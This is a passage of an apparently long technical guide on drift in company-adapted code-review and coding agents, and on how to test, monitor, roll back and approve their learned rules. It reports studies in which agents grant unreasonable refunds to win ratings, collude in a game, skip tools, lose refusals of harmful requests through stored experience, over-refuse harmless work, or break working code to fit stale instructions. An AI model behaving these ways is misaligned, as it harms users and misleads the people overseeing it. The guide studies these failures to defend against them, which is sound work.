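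*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which a model trains on tasks it invents itself. The model proposes a programming or maths task and tries to solve it, and a program checks the answer. Shi and colleagues tested the models' safety before this training, after it, and after training in which a separate language model reviewed the work. Attack success is the average rate at which harmful requests worked. Resistance measures how well a model avoids exploiting shortcuts suggested by remembered successes, and higher is better.

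| Original model | Attack success, before and after | Resistance, before and after | Resistance with outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6%, 24.1% | 53.7%, 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9%, 19.7% | 56.1%, 36.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2%, 21.1% | 58.5%, 53.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7%, 15.6% | 73.2%, 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1%, 16.0% | 56.1%, 29.3% | 53.7% |
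| Qwen3-8B | 19.2%, 12.8% | 61.0%, 34.1% | 73.2% |

Attack success rose in three of the six models and fell in the other three, although Shi and colleagues describe a general decline in safety. Resistance declined more consistently, falling in five models. Outside review improved resistance in those five and made no difference in the sixth. The reviewer was itself a Qwen model, so the benefit required feedback from outside the loop but not a person or a much stronger model. Most of the models also became better at programming during the original training, so a company tracking only programming scores would have missed the change.

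### Memories that lose their conditions

Drift can also happen while an agent tidies its own notes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use the term semantic drift for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. PAY-07 could change like this:

1. "Send one saved idempotency key with every retry of a charge, refund or renewal."
2. "Send one saved idempotency key with every retry."
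3. "Send an idempotency key with every request."

Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, but the last also applies to exchange rates and no longer requires retries to use the same key. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping a particular condition, that condition would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites. A citation check like GitHub's wouldn't necessarily catch the loss, because the payment code does send a key.

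Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the effect with ARC-AGI puzzles, which require a model to work out a rule from examples. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory. The model then went through them with the correct solutions available and updated its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles when it used the notes. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after refreshing the notes 50 times.

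They also ran a version with 33 puzzles ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The accuracy without notes may be slightly too high, because they selected only puzzles that the model could solve without notes. But that selection can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

The problem also affected newer models that managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory and reached 80% with it, but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end, but less than before. Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped unlike cases together, dropped the conditions that limited a lesson, or wrote lessons that fitted only the examples they had seen.

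As a model rewrites its notes, they also become less accurate about when things happened and how certain they were. According to *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), the share of memories with a distorted time rose from 8.4% to 69.7% over four rounds with a Gemma model. The share with distorted certainty, such as a plan recorded as a fact, rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With a Qwen model, both shares ended above 90%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for all of the increase. At the payments company, "we may lengthen the waits between retries" could turn into "we lengthened the waits" before anyone had decided to do so.

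Rewriting an agent's memory sometimes improves its recall. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent's final recall was 76% after a clean rewrite and 14% without one. The test used only three histories, but it shows why a company might want its agent to reorganise its notes. The safer method is to keep the original review comments and write each new summary from them rather than from the previous summary.

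### When one success becomes a habit

An agent can also learn too much from a single good result. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer service agent that kept a memory of its actions and the ratings it received. The agent was tested with ten fixed requests after every tenth round. It behaved safely until round 60, when its performance collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was one simulation with one model, and ten requests are too few for a precise failure rate. Still, it suggests that drift can be sudden, so watching for a gradual decline may not give any warning.

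Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through the ordinary programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these summaries in its input. Adding the summaries, with no change to the model's weights, lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

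Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9% and reduced successful attacks to 13.1%. This is a useful improvement from one instruction, but still far from the original behaviour. The requests were openly harmful, which is unusual in a company's issue tracker, so the result is better evidence that harmless notes can weaken an existing limit than of how often this would happen at work.

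Shao and colleagues didn't report a test of whether longer input alone could have caused the change in the coding agent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran such a test with agents that browsed the web or did simulated household tasks. On one set of harmful web requests, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 37% to 51% after it had accumulated experience from harmless tasks. When instructions of the same length replaced the experience, the rate was 38%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 17% to 22% with the experience but was 17% with the instructions. The content of the experience therefore seems to matter more than its length.

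Zhao and colleagues blame the kind of experience the agents stored, since agents learn from records of completed tasks how to continue but not when to stop. A company's merged pull requests have the same limitation. They contain thousands of examples of finished work but few of someone rightly refusing a task, because a refused task usually leaves no pull request. In the experiments, adding refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also made agents refuse harmless requests. The company should include some well-founded refusals and check that the agent still accepts ordinary work.

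### Rewards that favour shortcuts

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a shortcut does earn a higher reward. Their agents solved maths problems either directly, for a deduction of 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, for a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increased the expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

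Skipping the tool was thus often sensible on the easy problems. The mistake was to carry the habit over to the hard ones. Han and colleagues gave the agents up to five rounds of experience with easy problems, kept the results in their input, and then tested them on hard problems:

| Model | Tool use, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6%, 47.1% | 32.5%, 25.5% |
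| Qwen3-4B | 45.2%, 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2%, 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning | 57.3%, 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% |

The last two models had extra training that encouraged them to use the tool, but both still ended up less accurate than the untrained version. Accuracy didn't fall steadily, and the small loss for the original Qwen3-4B could be chance, but the decline in tool use is much clearer. A coding agent might similarly learn to avoid a slow test suite. After several small changes pass review without a full run, it might skip the full run on a change to payment retries.

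Han and colleagues also had eight agents play a game in which colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. Collusion spread over the three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but when six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero. Whether repeated experience makes agents worse therefore depends on which behaviour succeeds. In a separate bargaining game, DPO-trained agents mostly kept to their assigned roles throughout, so Han and colleagues generalise too far when they say that training gives only limited protection.

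### Ordinary requests in SEABench

The experiment was designed to reward skipping the tool or colluding. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for drift without such an obvious temptation. They created a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and other records. It first handled ordinary requests that encouraged it to be faster, more complete or more consistent, and it could update its instructions, memory or tools. They then stopped the updates and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. They gave the same tasks to a second agent that had never updated itself.

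The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. In one reported failure, an agent created a tool that hid sensitive information only if the user requested it, instead of by default. In others, agents wrote instructions containing words such as "always" or "all future", and these instructions later took priority over a safety instruction. PAY-07 could change in the same way if an agent turned a correction to one payment function into a rule for every request.

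Das and colleagues' main result is that the agents that updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, while the unchanged agents failed none. This comparison exaggerates the difference because they searched for cases in which the updated agent failed and the unchanged one didn't, revising each task up to five times. They acknowledge that these cases aren't necessarily typical.

They also report results for every version of the tasks that the search tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3%). In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did. The difference of about 8 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect, and it is still substantial. But the search had revised many of these tasks to provoke failures, so neither percentage is a failure rate for normal use.

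In the selected cases, the updated agents also completed more of the safety-test tasks than the unchanged agents (47.2% compared with 35.7%), so a company that looked only at completed work would have preferred them. Changes to tools caused the most failures, at 55.8% of tests, followed by changes to instructions at 38.8% and memory at 37.1%. A company may therefore need to check the scripts its agents write for themselves even more closely than their notes.

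Das and colleagues told the agents whether they had completed a task but never whether they had done it safely. This is realistic for faults that stay hidden, but it leaves out the correction that reviewers provide at many companies. If an agent at the payments company started to demand idempotency keys on exchange-rate requests, an experienced reviewer might object the same day.

### From experiments to years of code review

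Researchers haven't yet shown how often drift occurs when a company adapts its agents from its code review history. The most direct numbers appear to come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which uses 847 simulated workflows rather than observations of companies' agents. It projects that task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and that the need for human intervention roughly triples. The simulation's assumptions largely determine how fast its agents deteriorate.

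The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classifies a system as drifting if it scores low on a stability index, and that index includes the rate of human intervention. Drifting systems will therefore tend to need more intervention partly because of how he defines drift. The simulation also predicts that regular summaries of an agent's history would cut drift by 51.9%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found in tests that repeated summarising can cause it. Rath's percentages are a poor basis for forecasting failures or deciding how often to reset an agent. His categories may still help a company think of things to measure, such as changes in tool use or how often people have to step in.

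Cursor and OpenAI observed real users, but only over short periods, and they could describe only problems that somebody had noticed. Neither case shows what happens when a team's own review history shapes an agent for several years while the team itself changes. Reviewers might correct the agent before a bad habit spreads, or they might adopt the habit because they see it in every pull request. Atlassian's human reviewers wrote fewer comments once they had an agent, so the agent may also get less human feedback to correct it.

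Changing the base model makes long-term drift even harder to predict. If a company trains its own weights, switching to a new model may remove some of the agent's bad habits. But the company will probably copy its instruction files, memories and review history across, and the new model could learn the same habits from them. If PAY-07 has already lost its exception for exchange rates, a model that follows instructions more reliably will apply the mistake more consistently.

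## Testing, monitoring and undoing an adaptation

An update could improve every number on the payments company's dashboard and still remove the exception for exchange rates from PAY-07. The company needs tests that catch bad updates early, an alarm for any that get past the tests, and a quick way to restore the previous version.

### Five tests before a full release

The company should test one change at a time. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes A/B tests of coding agents in which one setup's score recovered to 41.13% after a round that bundled several changes, so nobody could attribute the gain to any one of them. A later round added only two checks, which kept reviewers' suggestions within the user's request, and the score rose from 39.75% to 42.36%. This gain is easier to interpret, but it may still be due to chance because scores had varied widely between earlier rounds.

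The company first tests the adapted agent by replaying pull requests that are newer than the data used for the adaptation. If the rules came from comments written up to June, it replays pull requests from July to September. Software restores each author's original code and hides the later commits and comments, and then the new version of the agent reviews the code. The company compares the agent's findings with what reviewers said at the time and with faults people found after the merge. Only about 16 pull requests a quarter contain the retry fault, so engineers should create more cases by moving the key inside the loop in sound code.

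Next, the company reruns its frozen case set, a fixed collection of past changes with checked answers that it never uses for adaptation. A set of 200 cases for the reviewing agent might have 120 changes with a fault that its rules cover and 80 sound changes that resemble faulty ones. The scoring rules also need to stay the same from run to run. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) uses a frozen set of 265 cases and counts errors, unfinished runs and empty reports as misses. If the company left such cases out of the score, an agent that crashes on difficult cases could score better than one that attempts them.

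The company then checks the behaviours that must stay the same under its specification for PAY-07, such as the amounts charged and the number and timing of retries. Repeating the checks with a neutral file of the same length can show whether the rules themselves caused a failure. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex CLI passed 67.7% of hidden tests with a rules file and 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the rules caused the loss and not the extra text. Even after 60 passes in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 5%, by the formula used earlier for the Microsoft rules.

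For the next two weeks, the new version reviews the same pull requests as the current one but stores its comments where authors can't see them. The company can compare the two versions' costs, crashes and comments, but not their resolution rates, because nobody can act on a hidden comment. Engineers can instead judge a sample of comments from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. A new version of a coding agent can also run alongside the current version, in a separate copy of the repository and without permission to push its changes.

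Finally, the company releases the new version to a random share of pull requests. Software should assign each pull request to a version when its author opens it, before either version has read it. The trial should include every repository where the agent will run, because a wider audience can change the results. When this happened at Atlassian, it had to retrain its comment ranker to bring the resolution rate back to about 40%.

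### How many comments a trial needs

Suppose authors act on 32% of the current version's comments, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 36%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of comments needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

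Here p₁ and p₂ are the two resolution rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.32 and 0.36, n is 7.84 × 0.448 / 0.0016, or about 2,200.

This formula treats every comment as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, an author in a hurry may ignore all the comments on a pull request, and a careful author may deal with all of them. To allow for this, the company multiplies n by

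1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of comments per pull request and ρ is the correlation between comments on the same one. With two comments per pull request and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the company needs 30% more, or about 2,860 comments per group. If the agent reviews 100 pull requests a week and each version gets half of them, the trial takes about 29 weeks.

Few companies will wait that long to test one update. If the company looks only for a rise from 32% to 42%, it needs about 470 comments per group, or five weeks' worth, but it then has to rely on the frozen cases and human judgement for smaller differences. It should set the end date in advance, because checking daily and stopping at the first significant result produces many false successes.

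If an agent stores memories that every later session in a repository can use, two versions tested on different pull requests in that repository would soon be working with the same memories. The company would have to randomly assign whole repositories to each version instead. Comments within a repository are also related, so ten repositories may provide too little evidence even if they produce thousands of comments.

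### Why the resolution rate can't pass a change alone

In the earlier example of drift, the resolution rate rose for three rounds while security comments nearly disappeared. Real products can have a similar imbalance. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests code review agents on changes with known defects, and reports that 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful but that it detected only 8.1% of the defects. The 78.0% is less certain because a language model judged the comments, and people checked its judgement on only 60 comments, all from a different system. Still, a company that tracked only the share of useful comments would not see how many defects the agent missed.

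The payments company should therefore look at several measures together:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved comments per pull request, by category | The agent has stopped raising security faults | Also falls when the code improves |
| Escaped defects, which people find after the merge | Faults that the agent missed | Takes months, and someone has to trace each fault to its pull request |
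| Reverts | Serious trouble soon after a merge | Rare, and often unrelated to the review |
| Human-audited sample | Wrong comments that authors obeyed, and faults in pull requests where the agent was silent | Expensive, so the sample is small |
| Reviewers' time | Extra work for people, which Meta found in its first trial of AI patches | Less time can also mean less careful review |

Reverts are too rare to decide most trials. Detecting a rise in the revert rate from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 pull requests in each group, or roughly a year and a half of work at the payments company. Even a single revert is still worth investigating straight away if it was clearly caused by a fault the agent missed.

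For the audit, engineers should check a random sample of pull requests for faults themselves, including those on which the agent posted nothing. If they audit only the agent's comments, they can measure its precision but not its recall. The estimate of precision will also be rough. With 100 comments from each version, the company can reliably detect a fall in precision from 75% to about 57%, but not to 70%.

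### What Atlassian measured

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long evaluation of Atlassian's reviewing agent in more than 1,900 of the company's repositories. Atlassian first tried the agent with a small group of engineers from two teams, widened the trial over a month, and then released the agent to everyone. A staged release like this limits the harm from a bad version, but a few teams may not represent the rest.

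The main measure was the share of comments where the code's author changed the commented lines and resolved the issue in the next commit. The share was 38.70% for the agent and 44.45% for human reviewers. Both figures cover only 10 to 15 July 2025, although the evaluation lasted a year. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues don't explain how they confirmed that an edit fixed the issue, or say how many comments were posted on those days. If the agent posted about 1,000, its rate has a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

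Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared 43,633 pull requests on which the agent had commented with 42,981 on which it hadn't. The median time from opening to merging was 14.35 hours with the agent's comments and 20.73 hours without them. People wrote an average of 2.87 comments per pull request in the first group and 4.45 in the second. However, the groups depended on where the agent chose to comment, so they may also differ in size, urgency or programming language. The researchers therefore checked the trend across all enabled repositories for a year before and about half a year after the wide release. Both measures fell significantly. This makes it less likely that the differences arose only because the agent commented on easier pull requests, but it can't separate the agent's effect from anything else that changed around the same time.

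Some of the published counts are hard to reconcile. The evaluation reports more than 54,000 comments over 12 months, an average of 2.1 per pull request, which implies about 26,000 pull requests. But the speed comparison includes 43,633 pull requests with comments from about half a year.

The more important gap is that the evaluation doesn't report escaped defects or reverts. Fewer human comments may mean that reviewers had less left to find, or that they looked less carefully because the agent had already reviewed the code. The claim that the agent improved software quality is based on feedback from engineers, such as one who said it had caught a typo that could have broken a feature. This feedback is evidence that individual comments were useful, but it doesn't show that there were fewer faults overall.

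In an offline test, however, only 7% of pull requests received at least one agent comment that matched a human reviewer's comment in position and meaning. A company that required a close match with past reviews would have rejected an agent whose comments developers often acted on. The step that checks each comment's facts showed almost no benefit in the same test, so Tantithamthavorn and colleagues recommend putting the other filter first. But agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of whether comments are true, and a fact check could remove many false comments without increasing that agreement.

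### What public benchmarks count

In the *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang and colleagues turned 234 human review comments into tests. A coding agent revises the code according to the reviewing agent's comments, and the reviewing agent gets credit if the revised code passes. As reviewers, Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests and Codex 20.1%. However, the benchmark doesn't penalise extra comments, and Claude Code posted 7.3 per pull request while Codex posted 1.8. Each agent passed 16 of the 42 tests that run the code, so the whole difference between them came from the other 192, which check the text of the code for a particular change.

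The benchmark also gives no credit for valid comments on issues that no human raised. Two people examined 92 comments from the tested agents and found 84% useful. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) makes the same objection to benchmarks that treat human comments as the correct answers, because an agent may give a good review that differs from the human one.

*AACR-Bench* partly solves this problem, because Zhang and colleagues had engineers check further issues that language models had proposed. The results also show that opposite behaviours can produce similar F1 scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had 39.9% precision and 10.1% recall inside Claude Code, for an F1 score of 16.1%. With only the code changes and their description, it had 8.7% precision and 42.9% recall, for an F1 score of 14.5%. The first setup would miss most faults, while the second would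 find more of them but raise mostly false alarms. All five models in the test had also helped to produce the list of issues, which probably raised their recall.

*CR-Bench-v2* starts from known defects instead of review comments. It has 584 cases, 174 of them verified, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. It therefore advises companies to use agents to assist reviewers and not to decide merges. It acknowledges that its filter for detectable defects may have excluded some that a person could catch. The code is also public, so the models may have seen it in training.

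None of these benchmarks contains PAY-07. They can help the company choose a product, but only its own cases can show whether an adaptation taught the agent the company's standards.

### An alarm for drift

After the release, the company can run the 200 frozen cases every week. Suppose the agent passed 92% of them when the company approved it. The score will vary a little by chance, and its standard error, the usual size of that variation, is

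√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 1.9 percentage points

A common lower limit is three standard errors below the baseline, which is about 86%. If the agent passes 172 cases or fewer, someone investigates. An agent whose true pass rate was still 92% would fall this low in about 0.3% of weeks, or about once every seven years.

The cost of so few false alarms is that the limit is slow to catch small declines:

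| True pass rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 88% | 22% |
| 85% | 69% |

Adding up four weeks of results makes a decline easier to detect. Over 800 results, the same calculation gives a limit of 712 passes, and an agent with a true pass rate of 88% has about an 82% chance of triggering the alarm.

The formula also assumes that every case has the same 92% chance of passing. With a fixed set, the agent may pass most cases every time and fail the same few every time, so its score will vary less than the formula predicts. The company can run the approved version ten times before the release and measure how much its score varies. If the score varies less than predicted, the company can set a stricter limit.

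A total score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the agent passes 184 cases, including ten about double charges, and then an update makes it fail all ten. It still passes 174, which isn't low enough to trigger the alarm. These ten cases need their own limit, and someone should look if even one fails.

### Comparison with the unadapted agent

Comparing each version with the one before it can miss a steady decline. If every monthly update makes the agent fail one more of the 200 cases, no single update will cause concern, but after a year the pass rate will have fallen from 92% to 86%. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline eventually reveals the decline, but not whether the adaptation caused it. The supplier may have changed the base model, or a new version of the model that judges the answers may be stricter.

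The company should therefore keep the original agent, which uses the same base model without the company's rules, memories, filter or training, and run it on the same cases on the same day. With invented scores, the comparison could show:

| Adapted agent | Original agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 92% to 86% | Stays at 80% | The adaptation has drifted |
| Falls from 92% to 86% | Falls from 80% to 74% | Something both agents depend on has changed |
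| Stays at 92% | Rises from 80% to 91% | The new base model no longer needs most of the adaptation |

Comparing the original and adapted agents case by case is more informative than comparing their totals. If the adapted agent fails 18 cases that the original passes, and passes only 6 that the original fails, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. An engineer can read the 18 cases and look for a rule that explains them.

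Comparing the two agents' ordinary comments on the same pull requests is also useful. When security comments had fallen from 10% to 1.8% of the adapted agent's output, they would still have made up about 10% of the original's. The company could also let the original agent review a random 5% of current work, excluding the payment code, where a missing rule could be expensive. When the supplier withdraws a base model, the company should run both agents on the old and new models in the same week so that it can connect the two series of scores.

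### Rules that no longer match the code

An agent can follow a rule perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the code has changed since the rule was written. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) measured how often the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects matched the code. It examined 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, and 184 rules about which parts of the code may import others.

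Most of the statements about locations were right. A program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but people checked a sample and found that many weren't meant to exist, such as placeholders in examples. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the README files that projects write for people. Developers had fixed 61% of the statements that became outdated, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. The study followed each statement for a median of 1.7 months, so it can't show how accurate an instruction file is after several years.

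The rules were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those rules stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, because their program missed violations of 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One project told agents not to import a library that its code imported in 107 places. Many such rules described the code a team wanted, but few were worded as goals.

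The payments company should check its existing code against PAY-07 on the day it adds the rule. If the old refund code still creates a new key for every retry, the company should note in the file that this code doesn't comply yet and that agents mustn't copy it.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu tested what agents do when an outdated instruction file conflicts with the code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the code consistently used another, then had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI changed working modules to fit the outdated instructions, which broke the project's tests in 17 of those runs.

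Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't redirect them. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report every conflict. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed.

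The sentence worked so well partly because the file was the outdated source in every project. At the payments company, the same sentence could do harm. An agent that favours existing code would keep the old two-second wait between retries, and might copy the faulty refund code instead of following PAY-07. The company could apply the sentence only to descriptions of the code, such as paths, commands and the name of the logging library, and not to rules for new code. Asking agents to report conflicts is useful in either case.

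An outdated instruction can also waste work without affecting the result. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found three real instructions that had become wrong after a code change. In 732 runs, agents fixed 22 bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One instruction was a test command for a folder that had moved, and agents ran it in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, but the agents had passed its output through another command, which reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the fix therefore tested nothing.

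The agents recovered and fixed nearly every bug, so a company that measured only success would not have noticed the problem. With the wrong command, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct one, an increase of a third. Deleting the command didn't reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. No agent corrected the instruction file in any run. The results don't show how common this waste is, because the three instructions aren't a random sample and agents never followed one of the three, which named a location that the tasks didn't require.

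The payments company can log how many tests each run executes and treat zero as a failure. A simple program can also check every path and command in the instruction files whenever a pull request moves code. That is the best time to check, because Ghimire and Damian found that developers who didn't correct a statement immediately often left it wrong for months.

### Rolling back

If an alarm proves justified, the company should restore the last version that passed its tests and repair the new one afterwards. It therefore needs to record which version each session loaded and what each version contained: the base model, instruction files, memories, filter, thresholds and any trained weights. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an anecdote about a group of agents whose copy of a skill catalogue kept drifting. The author stopped this by storing the catalogue in a file with a fingerprint,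 a short code that changes when the contents change, and checking the file each time an agent reloaded it.

| Part | How to restore it | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Revert the commit that changed the instruction file | Sessions that have already loaded the new text, and copies in other repositories |
| Memories | Restore a snapshot from before the change | Memories that an agent has since copied into other files |
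| Filter | Load the previous classifier and its thresholds | Comments that the new filter withheld, unless the company logged them |
| Weights | Load the earlier weights or remove the adapter | Nothing from the bad training, but the good lessons go too |

Deleting only the bad memory is riskier than restoring a snapshot, because the agent may have used that memory to write others. Waiting for the memory to expire isn't safe either, since agents may delay its expiry by using it.

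If the company tested parts together, it should restore them together. For example, a filter that learned from the new agent's comments may behave differently on the old agent's comments. The company should also practise a rollback and measure how long it takes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the reviewing agent asked for idempotency keys on exchange-rate requests for eight weeks before anyone objected. Restoring the old instruction file stops the comments in new sessions, but by then authors have added unnecessary keys in 30 pull requests. The coding agent will find that code when it looks for examples of how the company makes requests, and may copy it. If an agent has saved the practice as a memory, a citation check won't catch the error.

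The review history now also contains 30 accepted comments in favour of the wrong rule. If the next monthly update uses recent feedback, it could bring back the rule the company has just removed. To prevent this, the company has to label every comment, code change and memory with the version of the agent that produced it. It can then exclude the affected comments and the authors' responses from future adaptation, remove the affected changes from the search for past examples, and decide whether to take the extra keys out of the code.

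Human comments from those weeks need checking too. A reviewer who saw the agent ask for keys several times may have started asking for them himself. His comments would then look like independent support for the rule, even though he learned it from the agent. The company should tell its engineers which advice was wrong, or they may keep giving it after the agent has stopped.

The damage is harder to repair if the agent drifted towards reporting too little. If it stopped reporting security faults for eight weeks, there are no bad comments to exclude, and the faults are already in the merged code. The company would have to run the restored version on all of the roughly 800 pull requests from that period and have people examine the serious findings. Records from the 5% of work that the original agent reviewed can help show what the drifted agent missed, although the same engineers had been reading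 the drifted agent's comments on everything else.

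## What people should approve, and how

While the reviewing agent was flagging exchange-rate requests that lacked idempotency keys, people approved all 30 pull requests that added the keys. Each approval was reasonable because an unnecessary key does little harm, but the accepted comments became evidence for a rule that nobody had agreed to.

### A code change, a lesson and a process

People can approve three different things, and each decision reaches further than the one before:

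| What someone approves | The question to answer | What a wrong answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| A code change | Should the company merge this code? | One pull request |
| A lesson | Should agents do this from now on? | Every later task within the rule's scope |
| A process | May software draw lessons of this kind, from these records, with these tests? | Every lesson it activates until someone stops it |

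Approving a code change doesn't mean agreeing that an agent should learn a general rule from it. A pull request contains many choices, and the reviewer may care about only one of them. When the payments engineer moved the key above the loop, her colleague approved the whole change, including any variable she renamed along the way. He may also accept a clumsy fix because the release is tomorrow. Above all, he can't object to a general rule that nobody has shown him. If Copilot submitted the approval, no person has agreed to either the change or the rule.

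Claude Code's permission settings have a similar problem. Users can set rules that always allow certain commands. When they switch to auto mode, where a classifier checks commands, the product drops rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic explains that many users set these rules for convenience when they were approving actions by hand, and that the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. The organisation should be just as careful with old code approvals, because the people who gave them expected someone to review the next change too.

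### The approval request for PAY-07

The approver should be able to judge the rule without searching through old pull requests. With invented evidence and test results, the request could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Source comments | Seven comments by four reviewers on six pull requests, with the code and replies. One author objected that the payment provider detects duplicates. The reviewer answered that it does so only by key. |
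| Exact wording | The full text of PAY-07, as a diff against both agents' instruction files |
| Scope | The change specification, including what must stay the same |
| Test results | The reviewing agent catches all ten double-charge cases in the frozen set, compared with four without the rule. It posts one new false alarm on the 80 sound changes. |
| Counterexamples | Exchange-rate requests need no key. A new amount needs a new key. The false alarm was about a request for a customer's balance. The old refund code still breaks the rule. |
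| Owner | Payments team, through one named engineer |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 |
| Rollback | Revert the commit and restart running sessions. The team practised this in 12 minutes. |

The approval request can be an ordinary pull request that changes only the instruction files. If anyone edits the wording after approval, the approver should have to review it again, because even a small edit can change what a rule covers. For example, deleting the words "the request moves money" would extend the rule to exchange rates. Someone other than the rule's author should look for counterexamples, because the author already believes in the rule.

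The source comments should appear without names or job titles. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels giving the author's rank (Level 1 or Principal) and whether the author had used AI. Only the seniority label biased the ratings. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment concerned code authors rather than comment authors, but removing the titles has no drawback.

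### Who signs

A code owner of the affected files should approve a rule that affects one repository. Anthropic's guide to AI in pull request review also calls for a platform setting that blocks merges without a code owner's approval. The instruction file needs its own entry in CODEOWNERS, or the setting may not protect it.

If a rule covers several repositories, the technical lead of the team that owns it should sign it, and a code owner in each receiving repository should confirm that it fits the code there. PAY-07 therefore needs approval from the payments lead and a code owner from each of the three repositories. The head of engineering should sign any preference that covers the whole organisation, and the head of security should sign any change to a security limit, however small its scope. A process needs the same signature as its most far-reaching rule.

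Nobody should be the only approver of their own proposal. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's resolution rate shouldn't be the only approver either. An agent's approval shouldn't count towards the total number of approvals.

### Activating a rule first or asking first

The best argument for activating rules automatically is that while a good rule waits for approval, agents repeat the mistake it would have prevented. Anyone can delete a written rule in minutes, and real use reveals exceptions that an approver would have overlooked. Approvers also get tired, and approving a rule without scrutinising it only adds delay. Cursor already lets Bugbot promote its own learned rules, while engineers at Microsoft decide on each rule themselves.

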